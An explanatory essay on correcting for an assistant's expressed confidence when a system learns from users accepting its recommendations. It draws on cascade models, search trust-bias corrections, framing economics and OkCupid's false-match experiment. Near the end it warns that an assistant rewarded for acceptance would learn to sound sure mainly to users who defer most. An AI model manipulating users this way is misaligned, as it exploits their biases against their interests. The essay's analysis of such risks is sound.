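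The bottom row suggests a way to notice the error. As with the traveller listening to A, a learner that interprets its evidence correctly cannot expect to become more confident on average. This system can expect its confidence to rise from 90% to 97%, although only 90% of users will like the museum.

The error grows with repetition. Suppose the system assigns a 90% probability to a user liking modern art and recommends three modern art museums in a row, with the same acceptance rates each time. If she accepts all three recommendations, the probability should rise to about 91%. A system that used a ratio of 5 each time would raise it to 99.9%, and might stop offering her anything else.

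The user was right to defer in both examples, and the adviser was equally confident, but accepting the hotel had a likelihood ratio of 9, while accepting the museum had a ratio barely above 1. The claim about noise changed the behaviour of quiet-lovers but not of centre-lovers, so acceptance helped to tell them apart. The claim about the museum was about the user's own taste, and it influenced people who would like the museum almost as much as people who wouldn't. A system that predicts tastes more accurately may learn less from acceptance, because users have more reason to follow it without thinking.

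Many real recommendations combine the two kinds of claim. "You'll love this hotel, it's very quiet" includes a forecast about the user and a fact about the hotel. Her booking is good evidence of what she wants if she relied on the fact, but hardly any evidence if she relied on the forecast.

### Information cascades

The economics paper *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) studies a related problem, in which people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person has a private hint about whether it is worthwhile and sees what everyone before them chose, but not their hints.

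Suppose that hints are right 70% of the time and that the thing is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. The first person follows her hint. If the second person's hint points the other way, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. If the first two people both adopt, the third should adopt even if his own hint is unfavourable, because their choices together outweigh it. Others then can't infer his hint from his choice, so the fourth person and everyone after him are in the same position as the third. This is an information cascade. According to the paper's formula, about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong option when hints are this accurate.

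If ten people in a row adopt something, an observer should be 75% sure that it is worthwhile, because only the first two adoptions carried any information. An observer who treated each adoption as a separate favourable hint would wrongly be 99.98% sure.

The museum-goer is almost in the position of the third person in the line, since the forecast nearly always outweighs her own impression. But the people in the 1992 model know that choices made within a cascade are uninformative, so they remain only 75% sure however many people adopt. The system that reaches 98% counts such choices as new evidence, as the careless observer does. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later work, calls this correlation neglect, or treating information from a common source as independent. The mistake is less excusable in the system than in a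 person in a crowd, because the common source is the system's own forecast.

The review also shows that a cascade can start with a single choice if everyone else knows that the first person has slightly better information. A widely trusted AI adviser is in a similar position each time it gives advice before the user has formed an opinion. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, avoided this problem by having its judges vote from most junior to most senior, so that the junior judges could not follow their elders. As in the museum example, rejections are informative in these models because a person who goes against a cascade probably has strong evidence of her own.

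There is some evidence that this kind of feedback has large-scale effects. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses a Bayesian model to show that a feedback loop between people and language models, combined with too much trust, can leave a whole population confident of something false. It also found that the range of concepts in real chatbot conversations narrowed when developers released new versions of a model. The paper calls this partial support for its hypothesis, but the narrowing could have other causes, such as a change in who was using the chatbot.

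*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated shoppers whose purchases became training data for the system that advised them. Individual shoppers bought a wider range of items, but under most of the recommenders, purchases as a whole became concentrated on fewer items. A developer who looked only at individual users would have missed this concentration.

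### Advice that changes what people like

In all the examples so far, the user's tastes stayed the same but were hard to infer. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) distinguishes loops in which a recommender retrains on responses to its own recommendations from loops in which its suggestions change users' preferences. Double counting is of the first kind. In the second kind, a forecast can help bring about the preference it predicts.

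For example, in the music experiment in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, 30 people rated 64 songs. About three months later, they heard ten-second excerpts from the 15 they had liked most and the 15 they had liked least. Before each excerpt, one of three recommenders told them "You will like the upcoming song" or "You will dislike the upcoming song". The recommenders were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Being told they would dislike a song they had previously liked lowered people's ratings by 0.78 points on a nine-point scale, and being told they would like a song they had disliked raised their ratings by 0.55 points.

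Some of this could be sensible inference, since a listener may not be sure what she thinks of a song after ten seconds and could reasonably give some weight to a good forecast. But then she should have ignored the recommender that was right half the time and leaned against the one that was usually wrong. The main analysis found no sign that the effect of the forecasts differed between recommenders. A further analysis, comparing ratings of the same songs, found that forecasts of dislike lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point more when they came from the most accurate recommender than from the least accurate. Forecasts of liking showed no such difference. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a larger role for accuracy, but the forecasts seem to have influenced people more than their information justified.

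Ratings alone can't show whether listeners enjoyed the songs more or only said that they did, in which case the ratings are wrong. Even if a cheerful forecast did increase their enjoyment, which would make the ratings accurate and benefit the listeners, a developer could still misread the data. Suppose that 60 of 100 guests would enjoy a hotel's breakfast anyway, and that hearing "I'm sure you'll love it" makes another 10 enjoy it. The developer will then record 70 satisfied guests. Seventy percent is the correct forecast for people who will hear the same promise, but it is 10 percentage points too high for people who choose a hotel without advice.

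Accepting something may also change what a person wants later. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that when annotators' choices between AI answers were secretly swapped, they missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. The paper cites earlier experiments in which secretly swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. If recommendations work the same way, a user who accepts something on an adviser's word may come to prefer it because she accepted it, and her later unprompted choices would then seem to confirm the adviser's forecast.

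It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary advice. People who don't notice that two chatbot answers have been swapped may not have cared much about either, and a traveller is unlikely to forget which hotel she paid for. The effect is more plausible for small, frequent choices such as songs and videos, which recommenders also record most often.

### Are choices that depend on wording mistakes?

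Welfare economists disagree about how to treat people whose choices change with how the options are presented. Bernheim and Rangel propose a cautious rule that ranks neither of two options above the other when a person's choice between them depends on the presentation. The rule applies only if the options themselves stay the same, and Bernheim and Rangel define options partly by the information available to the chooser. So a hotel with a 90% chance of being quiet and a hotel with a 60% chance are different options, and a traveller who books only the first has not contradicted herself. If an assistant picked its confidence phrases at random, however, the option would be the same under both phrases, and her choices would conflict.

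Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating an option from its presentation by asking whether a feature would still matter if somebody else made the choice. A car's colour would still matter to its driver, but the order in which a salesman listed the cars would not. By this test, an adviser's tone is not part of a hotel, because the room is equally quiet however the guest came to book it. The statement "You will like the upcoming song" is harder to classify. If hearing the statement makes the song more enjoyable, it would do so even if somebody else had picked the song, so the statement is arguably part of the option.

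Bernheim and Rangel would disregard a choice when the person misunderstood her options, perhaps because she overlooked or forgot something she could have known. They call such a choice a mistake if it conflicts with what she chooses when she understands her options. For example, American visitors to Britain may look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. By this standard, a traveller who has seen B's record and still takes "I'm sure" to mean 90% may be making a mistake. A first-time user who takes it the same way is not making a mistake, because the record was not available to her, but she is just as likely to have a noisy night.

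In their paper on framing effects, Goldin and Reck note that economists usually see each person choose under only one frame and can't tell whose choices would have changed under another, so they propose working with groups instead. Suppose that 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If the default only ever moves people towards itself, 40% would share their data under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% go along with the default. Among those who choose consistently, 40 in 75, or 53%, want to share. Inferring the preferences of the other 25% requires further assumptions.

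This method would give a badly wrong answer if applied carelessly to the hotel example. After "I'm sure", 50% of all users book the quiet hotel, and after "I think", 20% do. A developer who treated the phrases as frames would set aside the 30% whose choice depends on the wording. Of the remaining 70 in every 100 users, 20 book the quiet hotel, so the developer would estimate that only 29% of users want quiet, when in fact half do. Only users who want quiet had a reason to respond to A's confidence, so everyone the developer set aside wanted quiet.

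Goldin and Reck's definition of a frame rules out this application. They point out that a person who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not showing a framing effect, because the season changes which one she prefers. A's confidence similarly changes which hotel someone who loves quiet has reason to prefer. Goldin and Reck also warn that people who respond to a frame may differ from people who don't, and their pension data support this. Employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to join the plan.

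The method also assumes that people have preferences that don't depend on framing. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises the idea, common in behavioural economics, that stable preferences lie beneath people's inconsistent choices. The criticism has little force for someone who has slept badly beside main roads for twenty years and so probably has a stable preference for quiet. It is more serious for a listener whose opinion of a song depends on what she heard just before it, because there may be no separate fact about how much she likes the song.

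Wording can influence people beyond the information it conveys, and this extra influence is not necessarily a mistake. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) analyses this problem for defaults. People often behave as if leaving the default cost them something. That cost may be real, if comparing the alternatives takes effort, or an illusion, if they never thought about the alternatives. Choices can show how large the apparent cost is, but not how much of it is real, and Goldin and Reck call this uncertainty normative ambiguity.

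The best policy depends on how much of the apparent cost is real. For one firm's pension plan, they calculate that if the real cost is less than 8% of the apparent cost, or about $160 for the median employee, the employer should push everyone to make an active choice. If it is more, the employer should set a default that few people will want to leave. This calculation assumes that employees who choose actively choose well.

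Confident wording can create the same ambiguity. Suppose a traveller will pay €10 more for a hotel after a warm "I'm sure" than after a plain "90%", although she knows the two mean the same thing. She may be paying for reassurance, because she will worry less before the trip. Or the warm wording may have made her forget the one chance in ten of a noisy night. Her booking looks the same either way. A system that learns to use the warmer phrase gives her something she values in the first case, but costs her €10 in the second.

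## How should a system that learns from acceptance correct for expressed confidence?

Search engines faced a version of this problem long before chat assistants. They learn from clicks, and people click most on the top results. A click there may mean that the page looked useful or that the user trusted the engine's ranking. A high rank is therefore a confidence cue, much like "I'm sure", and researchers have developed ways to correct for it.

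### Trust bias in search

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) recorded students' eye movements while they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. Google's first result may have been better, so for some students the researchers secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the whole list. Students still clicked more on highly ranked results, even when they had also looked at more relevant ones. The researchers called this trust bias. But the students also took the results themselves into account. When the list was reversed, the average rank of the results they clicked went from 2.66 to 4.03. This part of the study had usable recordings from only 16 students.

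Users can sensibly trust a good search engine when a short description says little about a page. But their clicks still mislead a system that learns from them, because the clicks partly reflect the system's own ranking, which is then counted twice, as in the museum forecast.

*Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents the first mathematical model of trust bias, fitted to search logs from Gmail and Google Drive. Most of the inferred errors were clicks on irrelevant results near the top of the page. Users tended to judge relevant results accurately, even lower down. If confident wording works the same way, it mainly makes people accept more bad recommendations.

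### Why reweighting clicks is not enough

In this model, a user reads the result at a given rank with probability θ. Once she has read it, she clicks with probability ε⁺ if it is relevant and ε⁻ if it isn't. If *r* is the probability that the result is relevant, then

P(click) = θ[ε⁺*r* + ε⁻(1 − *r*)] = α*r* + β

where α = θ(ε⁺ − ε⁻) and β = θε⁻. So β is the click rate for irrelevant results at that rank, and α is how much higher the rate is for relevant ones. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, put the model in this form and used it to show what was wrong with earlier corrections.

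The usual correction, inverse propensity scoring, divides each click by the probability that the user read the result. Suppose users behave like this:

| Position | Chance of reading | Click rate if relevant | Click rate if irrelevant | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Second | 50% | 45% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Counting each second-place click twice makes up for the lower chance that users read the second result. Relevant results then score 90% in either position, but irrelevant results score 40% in first place and only 20% in second. A result that a quarter of users want would score 37.5% in second place, less than an irrelevant result in first. Counting second-place clicks four times would give irrelevant results the same score in both positions, but relevant results would then score twice as much in second place as in first.

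No single weight works, because the right weight depends on how relevant the result is, which the system has to estimate. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that this is true of reweighting in general, except when the click rates for relevant and irrelevant results change in the same proportion from one rank to another, which they think practically never happens.

Their solution, the affine correction, subtracts β before dividing by α:

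score = (click − β) / α

where a click counts as 1 and no click as 0. In first place, a click scores (1 − 0.4)/0.5 = 1.2 and no click scores −0.8. If 100 users see an irrelevant result there, 40 click and 60 don't, and the scores add up to zero. A relevant result gets 90 clicks and averages 1. In both cases the average score equals the true relevance. If β is zero at every rank, the method reduces to ordinary reweighting.

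Vardasbi and colleagues tested the correction on two public collections of about 30,000 search queries each, in which experts had labelled the relevance of the results. They trained a deliberately mediocre ranker on 20 queries, simulated up to 8 million clicks on its rankings, and trained new rankers on those clicks. Without any correction, the new rankers stopped improving after about 300,000 clicks. Reweighting helped, but the rankers still performed considerably worse than one trained on the true labels. The affine correction did best with more than a million clicks, and it almost closed this gap unless users paid very little attention to lower results. With few clicks, it did about as well as reweighting or slightly worse. It also worked well when the researchers estimated α and β from the clicks instead of using the true values.

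The simulated clicks followed the model's assumptions exactly, so this test shows only that the correction works if the model is right. The evidence about real people comes from Agarwal and colleagues, whose model fitted actual clicks better than one that left out trust. Their correction was a form of reweighting, which the later proof shows cannot fully remove trust bias. It still improved search results in live tests, so an imperfect correction can be worth making.

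Estimating α and β is difficult because it requires knowing which results are relevant, and finding that out requires α and β. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2021), in *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, show that wrong values leave some bias no matter how many clicks are collected. Their alternative doesn't need α or β in advance. It assumes that relevant results get noticeably more clicks, and sorts the results at each rank into two groups by click rate. In simulations, it did at least as well as the affine correction.

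Oosterhuis (2023), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, kept the α and β model but combined the clicks with predictions of what users prefer. When users saw five results at a time, this method needed fewer than a million logged interactions to do as well as reweighting with a billion. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Biased Continuous Feedback* (2023) extends the trust correction to feedback on a continuous scale, which might suit assistants that collect more than a yes or no.

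### The same correction for confident advice

These methods deal with rank, not wording. The following adaptation to confidence is an illustration with invented numbers. A recommendation counts as suitable if the user would be glad to have taken it.

| The assistant says | Suitable ones accepted | Unsuitable ones accepted | α | β | Overall acceptance | Implied share suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
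| "I'm sure" | 95% | 45% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 85% | (0.85 − 0.45)/0.5 = 80% |
| "I think" | 70% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.20 | 50% | (0.50 − 0.20)/0.5 = 60% |

The acceptance rates differ by 35 percentage points, but only 10 come from more of the "I'm sure" recommendations being suitable. The other 25 are the difference in β, the extra acceptance that the phrase adds for suitable and unsuitable recommendations alike.

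A developer who took acceptance at face value would think the "I'm sure" recommendations were better by 35 points, when the real difference is 20. A developer who treated all influence of wording as distortion might rescale the data to give both groups the same acceptance rate. That would erase the real difference and teach the system that the assistant's confidence was unrelated to whether a recommendation was suitable. The affine correction avoids both mistakes without requiring the developer to decide whether users were right to defer. If "I'm sure" were merely persuasive, with 75% of recommendations suitable after either wording, the acceptance rates would be 82.5% and 57.5%, and the correction would return 75% for both.

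The correction scores an acceptance at 1.1 after "I'm sure" and 1.6 after "I think", and a rejection at −0.9 and −0.4. So the system should give less weight to acceptances of confident advice and more weight to rejections of it. These scores are right on average over many users and are not probabilities. By Bayes' rule, a recommendation that a user accepted is 89% likely to be suitable after "I'm sure" and 84% likely after "I think". The confident recommendation is still more likely to be suitable because its probability was 80% before the user responded, compared with 60% for the other.

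Confidence can also raise α and leave β unchanged. In the earlier example of the distant hotel, saying "I'm sure" instead of "I think" raised bookings among quiet-lovers from 30% to 90% and left centre-lovers at 10%. For estimating how many users love quiet, β is therefore 0.1 for both phrases, while α is 0.2 for "I think" and 0.8 for "I'm sure". A fifth of all users booked after "I think" and half after "I'm sure", and the formula correctly gives 50% quiet-lovers in both cases. A developer who assumed that confidence always raises acceptance whether or not the option suits the user, as trust in a search engine seems to, would get the wrong estimate.

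The museum forecast is the difficult case, because its acceptance rates of 95% and 90% make α only 0.05. The formula still works in principle, but dividing by 0.05 turns a one-percentage-point error in the measured acceptance rate into a 20-point error in the estimate. Vardasbi and colleagues note that if α were zero, there would be nothing to learn from the clicks.

### How a developer might learn α and β

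The table assumed the developer knew how often users accept unsuitable recommendations. A log of acceptances doesn't contain this information, because many combinations of α, β and suitability could produce an 85% acceptance rate.

The same page can appear at different ranks for different queries or users, which helps search engines separate its relevance from the effect of its rank. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) shows that without enough of this overlap, recovering relevance from clicks can be impossible, even in large datasets. Its proof covers attention to different ranks, and it leaves trust bias to future work. An assistant may have less overlap than a search engine. If it says "I'm sure" about a particular hotel to everybody, we can't tell the hotel's appeal from the effect of the phrase using the log.

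Later outcomes are the most direct remedy. A shop can see which items customers return, and a travel company can ask guests a week later whether they would book the same hotel again. But these outcomes usually cover only what people accepted. Here is what happens to 100 recommendations with each phrase, using the acceptance rates above:

| | Accepted, suitable | Accepted, unsuitable | Rejected, suitable | Rejected, unsuitable |
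|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure" | 76 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| "I think" | 42 | 8 | 18 | 32 |

A developer who sees outcomes only for accepted recommendations will find that 89% were suitable after "I'm sure" and 84% after "I think". This 5-point gap understates the 20-point difference across all recommendations, because users rejected most of the unsuitable ones that came with "I think". Without information about the rejected recommendations, the developer could conclude only that the overall share of suitable recommendations was between 76% and 91% after "I'm sure" and between 42% and 92% after "I think", so they couldn't be certain that the confident ones were better.

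Other guests can supply missing facts, such as how noisy a hotel is, since somebody will have stayed in most of the hotels a particular traveller turned down. For a matter of taste, the developer has to wait for the user to try the rejected option later without a recommendation, and few users will. Returns also miss some regretted purchases, because people keep things that are too much trouble to send back.

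### Withholding the cue

A developer can also omit the confidence phrase from a random share of recommendations and privately record the omitted phrase. The recommendations with and without the phrase are then otherwise alike on average, so any difference in acceptance is due to the phrase.

Suppose that without a phrase, users accept 80% of suitable recommendations and 30% of unsuitable ones. They will accept 70% of those that would have come with "I'm sure" and 60% of those that would have come with "I think". When the phrases were shown, the rates were 85% and 50%, so "I'm sure" adds 15 points and "I think" takes away 10. The 10-point gap that remains without the phrases can't be an effect of wording that users never saw, so it suggests that the assistant's confidence is informative. The size of the gap also depends on how well users can tell good recommendations from bad ones on their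 own, so it doesn't show how informative the confidence is. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that randomising search results is enough to measure attention to each rank but not to estimate trust bias. The developer therefore needs some outcomes as well. If they show that α is 0.5 without a phrase, the 10-point gap implies a 20-point difference in how often the recommendations are suitable.

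It's hard to withhold confidence completely, because a plain statement like "It's quiet" may already sound sure, as the reward models' scores in *Relying on the Unreliable* suggested. A neutral note, such as "no confidence estimate for this one", would probably give a cleaner comparison.

Showing false confidence at random would harm users more than leaving out the confidence phrase at random, even if it made a more powerful experiment. The traveller with a chain hotel worth 0.7 averages 0.8 when she follows Assistant A's phrases. If A leaves out the phrase and she knows that the omission is random, she books anyway and averages 0.75, a loss of 0.05. If A swaps the phrases, she books hotels worth 0.6 and turns down hotels worth 0.9, so she averages 0.65, a loss three times as large.

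False phrases also weaken the cue whose effect the developer wants to measure. If A chose its phrase by coin toss for a fifth of its recommendations, the likelihood ratio of "I'm sure" would drop from 3 to about 2.2, and the phrase would indicate a probability of 87% instead of 90%. Users who noticed would rightly rely on it less, and users who read about the experiment might stop relying on it altogether.

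The dating site OkCupid ran an experiment of this kind. Rudder (2014), in *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, explains that the site worried that its match percentages worked only because users believed them. It therefore told some pairs with a true match of 30% that they were a 90% match, and some good matches that they were bad ones. Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users* gives the chance that a pair went on to exchange four messages, which OkCupid counts as a real conversation:

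| True match | Site displayed 30% | Site displayed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

When users saw the true match percentages, good matches were 10 percentage points more likely than bad ones to have a conversation. The true match accounts for 3 to 6 of those points and the displayed number for the other 4 to 7, depending on which is changed first. The percentage was both informative and persuasive, so a system that took conversations at face value would have overestimated the effect of its matching by about a factor of two. Rudder concluded that suggestion made people actually like each other. A commenter objected that trust in the percentage may lead users to exchange four polite messages with someone who bores them, in which case the conversations show deference rather than liking.

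OkCupid later told the users their correct percentages, but some were angry, including one who said she had turned down many men because of the numbers. Another commenter accepted the site's other experiments as ordinary testing but called this one lying. In one of the others, OkCupid had hidden the text of some profiles half the time and found that the text accounted for less than 10% of people's ratings. So the site had already learned something about a cue by withholding it, without telling anyone anything false.

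A developer may not need to run an experiment. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much attention different ranks receive without disrupting users' searches. It used cases where several versions of a search engine had placed the same page at different ranks. A developer could similarly compare how often users accept the same hotel from two versions of an assistant that differ in how sure they are about it, and each version could be reporting its confidence honestly. But if the newer version is surer because it draws on more reviews, its recommendations may differ in other ways too.

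### People who choose the same way under both wordings

The method that Goldin and Reck applied to the data-sharing example, which relies on people whose choices don't depend on the frame, can be written as a formula. Suppose that a share *a* of people choose an option when the frame works against it, and a share *b* choose it when the frame favours it. Then

share of consistent choosers who prefer it = *a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*)

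The people in *a* chose the option even though the frame discouraged it, and the people in 1 − *b* refused it even though the frame encouraged it.

At the American firm Goldin and Reck studied, 49.1% of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to opt in, and 85.9% stayed in when they were enrolled by default. The formula gives 0.491/(0.491 + 0.141), so 77.7% of consistent employees preferred to join. The remaining 36.8% of employees followed the default, and Goldin and Reck estimate that between 56% and 71% of them wanted to join, depending on the assumptions. Without any assumption about this group, they can conclude only that between 49% and 86% of all employees wanted to join.

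The method assumes that the frame does not affect which option a person prefers, that people meet each frame at random, that the frame only ever pushes people towards the option it favours, and that people who choose the same way under both frames are choosing what they want. An informative confidence phrase violates the first assumption, as the hotel example showed, and the second, because it appears more often with better hotels. Withholding phrases at random would fix the second problem, but the phrases would still affect which option people prefer. The third assumption may also fail if some users distrust an adviser who sounds too sure. Such users bias the estimate towards 50%.

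Goldin and Reck considered a similar problem with the pension default, which employees might have taken as advice from their employer. They argue that this is unlikely, because employees who weren't automatically enrolled would then be expected to move their contributions to the default rate, and they didn't. A developer could look for similar evidence about confidence, for example by checking whether "I'm sure it's quiet" affects guests who have already stayed at the hotel. They know how quiet it is, so if the phrase still makes them more likely to book, it isn't because they learned something about the noise.

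The method works best when the wordings convey the same information. Suppose the assistant randomly says either a plain "90%" or a warm "I'm sure, 90%", and 30% of users book after the plain version and 45% after the warm one. Then 30 in every 100 users would book either way and 55 would refuse either way. Among these 85 consistent users, 35% prefer the hotel, and the share among all users is between 30% and 45%.

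Goldin and Reck suggest learning about the people whom wording does sway by changing something, such as time pressure, that affects how easily a frame sways people but not what they want. They extend their data-sharing example, in which 53% of consistent customers wanted to share, to a setting where customers decide more carefully. There, 45% share under opt-in and 50% under opt-out, so another 20 in every 100 customers choose consistently, and only 5 of those 20 want to share. In this example, a developer who studied only the initially consistent customers would miss that easily swayed customers want something quite different.

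### Inferring goals and biases together

Fixed values of α and β treat all users alike, although some people defer to confident advice much more than others. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, describe an assistant that learns about each user's goals and biases at the same time, from how she responds to its advice. In their model, the user first picks the best option she can think of and then considers the assistant's suggestion. She switches with probability

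1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × gain))

where the gain is how much better she thinks the suggestion is, and *b* is how reliably she chooses the better option. If she sees no difference, she switches half the time. After each response, the assistant updates its beliefs about what she wants and what biases she has.

The test used simulated users who planned a day trip from 100 sights. About half had a bias that made them refuse to consider sights more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that didn't allow for this could mistake a refusal to visit a distant gallery for a dislike of art. After 11 interactions, the assistant that inferred who had the bias produced better trips than versions that assumed everyone or nobody had it.

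After 18 interactions, the assistant also beat methods that learned the user's goals and then planned the trip themselves. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of this advantage to users' freedom to ignore bad advice, since the assistant's estimates of their goals were only slightly better than those of the other methods. Confident wording may reduce this advantage because it makes bad advice harder to ignore.

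De Peuter and Kaski's model doesn't include expressed confidence, but a developer could add a number for how much "I'm sure" sways each user. The assistant would then have to distinguish a user's tastes from a habit of deferring. Suppose half of users are art lovers who ignore the assistant's confidence, and accept 90% of art museums and 10% of railway museums. The other half are followers, who accept 90% of whatever the assistant is sure about. If a user accepts a confident recommendation of an art museum, the assistant learns nothing about which kind she is. If she then accepts a confident recommendation of a railway museum, she has a 90% chance of being a follower. Their assistant gives some preference to suggestions that different kinds of user would answer differently. It could do so without false confidence by choosing among museums it is sure about.

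The simulated users behaved as the assistant's model assumed, apart from small errors in the range of goals it could consider, but real users won't behave that way. De Peuter and Kaski also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that it is not always possible to infer goals and biases together, even from unlimited observations of behaviour. They warn that an assistant with an accurate model of a person's biases could exploit those biases. If the developer also rewarded acceptance, the assistant would learn to say "I'm sure" most often to the users who defer to it most.

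### Choosing a correction

All these corrections require a record of the wording used with each recommendation, and preferably of the assistant's underlying confidence. If the developer didn't save these, later analysis can't recover them. How to treat an acceptance then depends on whether the cue is informative and whether it concerns a fact or the user's own taste. Many real cues, like OkCupid's percentages, are partly informative and partly persuasive, so they need some of each treatment.

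| Cue | Confidence about a fact ("I'm sure it's quiet") | Confidence about the user's taste ("I'm sure you'll like it") |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | Count the acceptance as evidence that she wants quiet, allowing for how likely quiet seemed to her. Keep the real difference in quality between confident and hesitant recommendations. | Keep the original forecast and add very little for an acceptance. Give more weight to rejections and to what she chooses without advice. |
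| Merely persuasive | If she believed the claim, still count the acceptance as evidence that she wants quiet, but not as evidence that the hotel is quiet. Check the hotel against other guests' experience. | Give the acceptance little weight. Withhold the phrase at random to measure its effect, and rely on people who choose the same way with and without it. |
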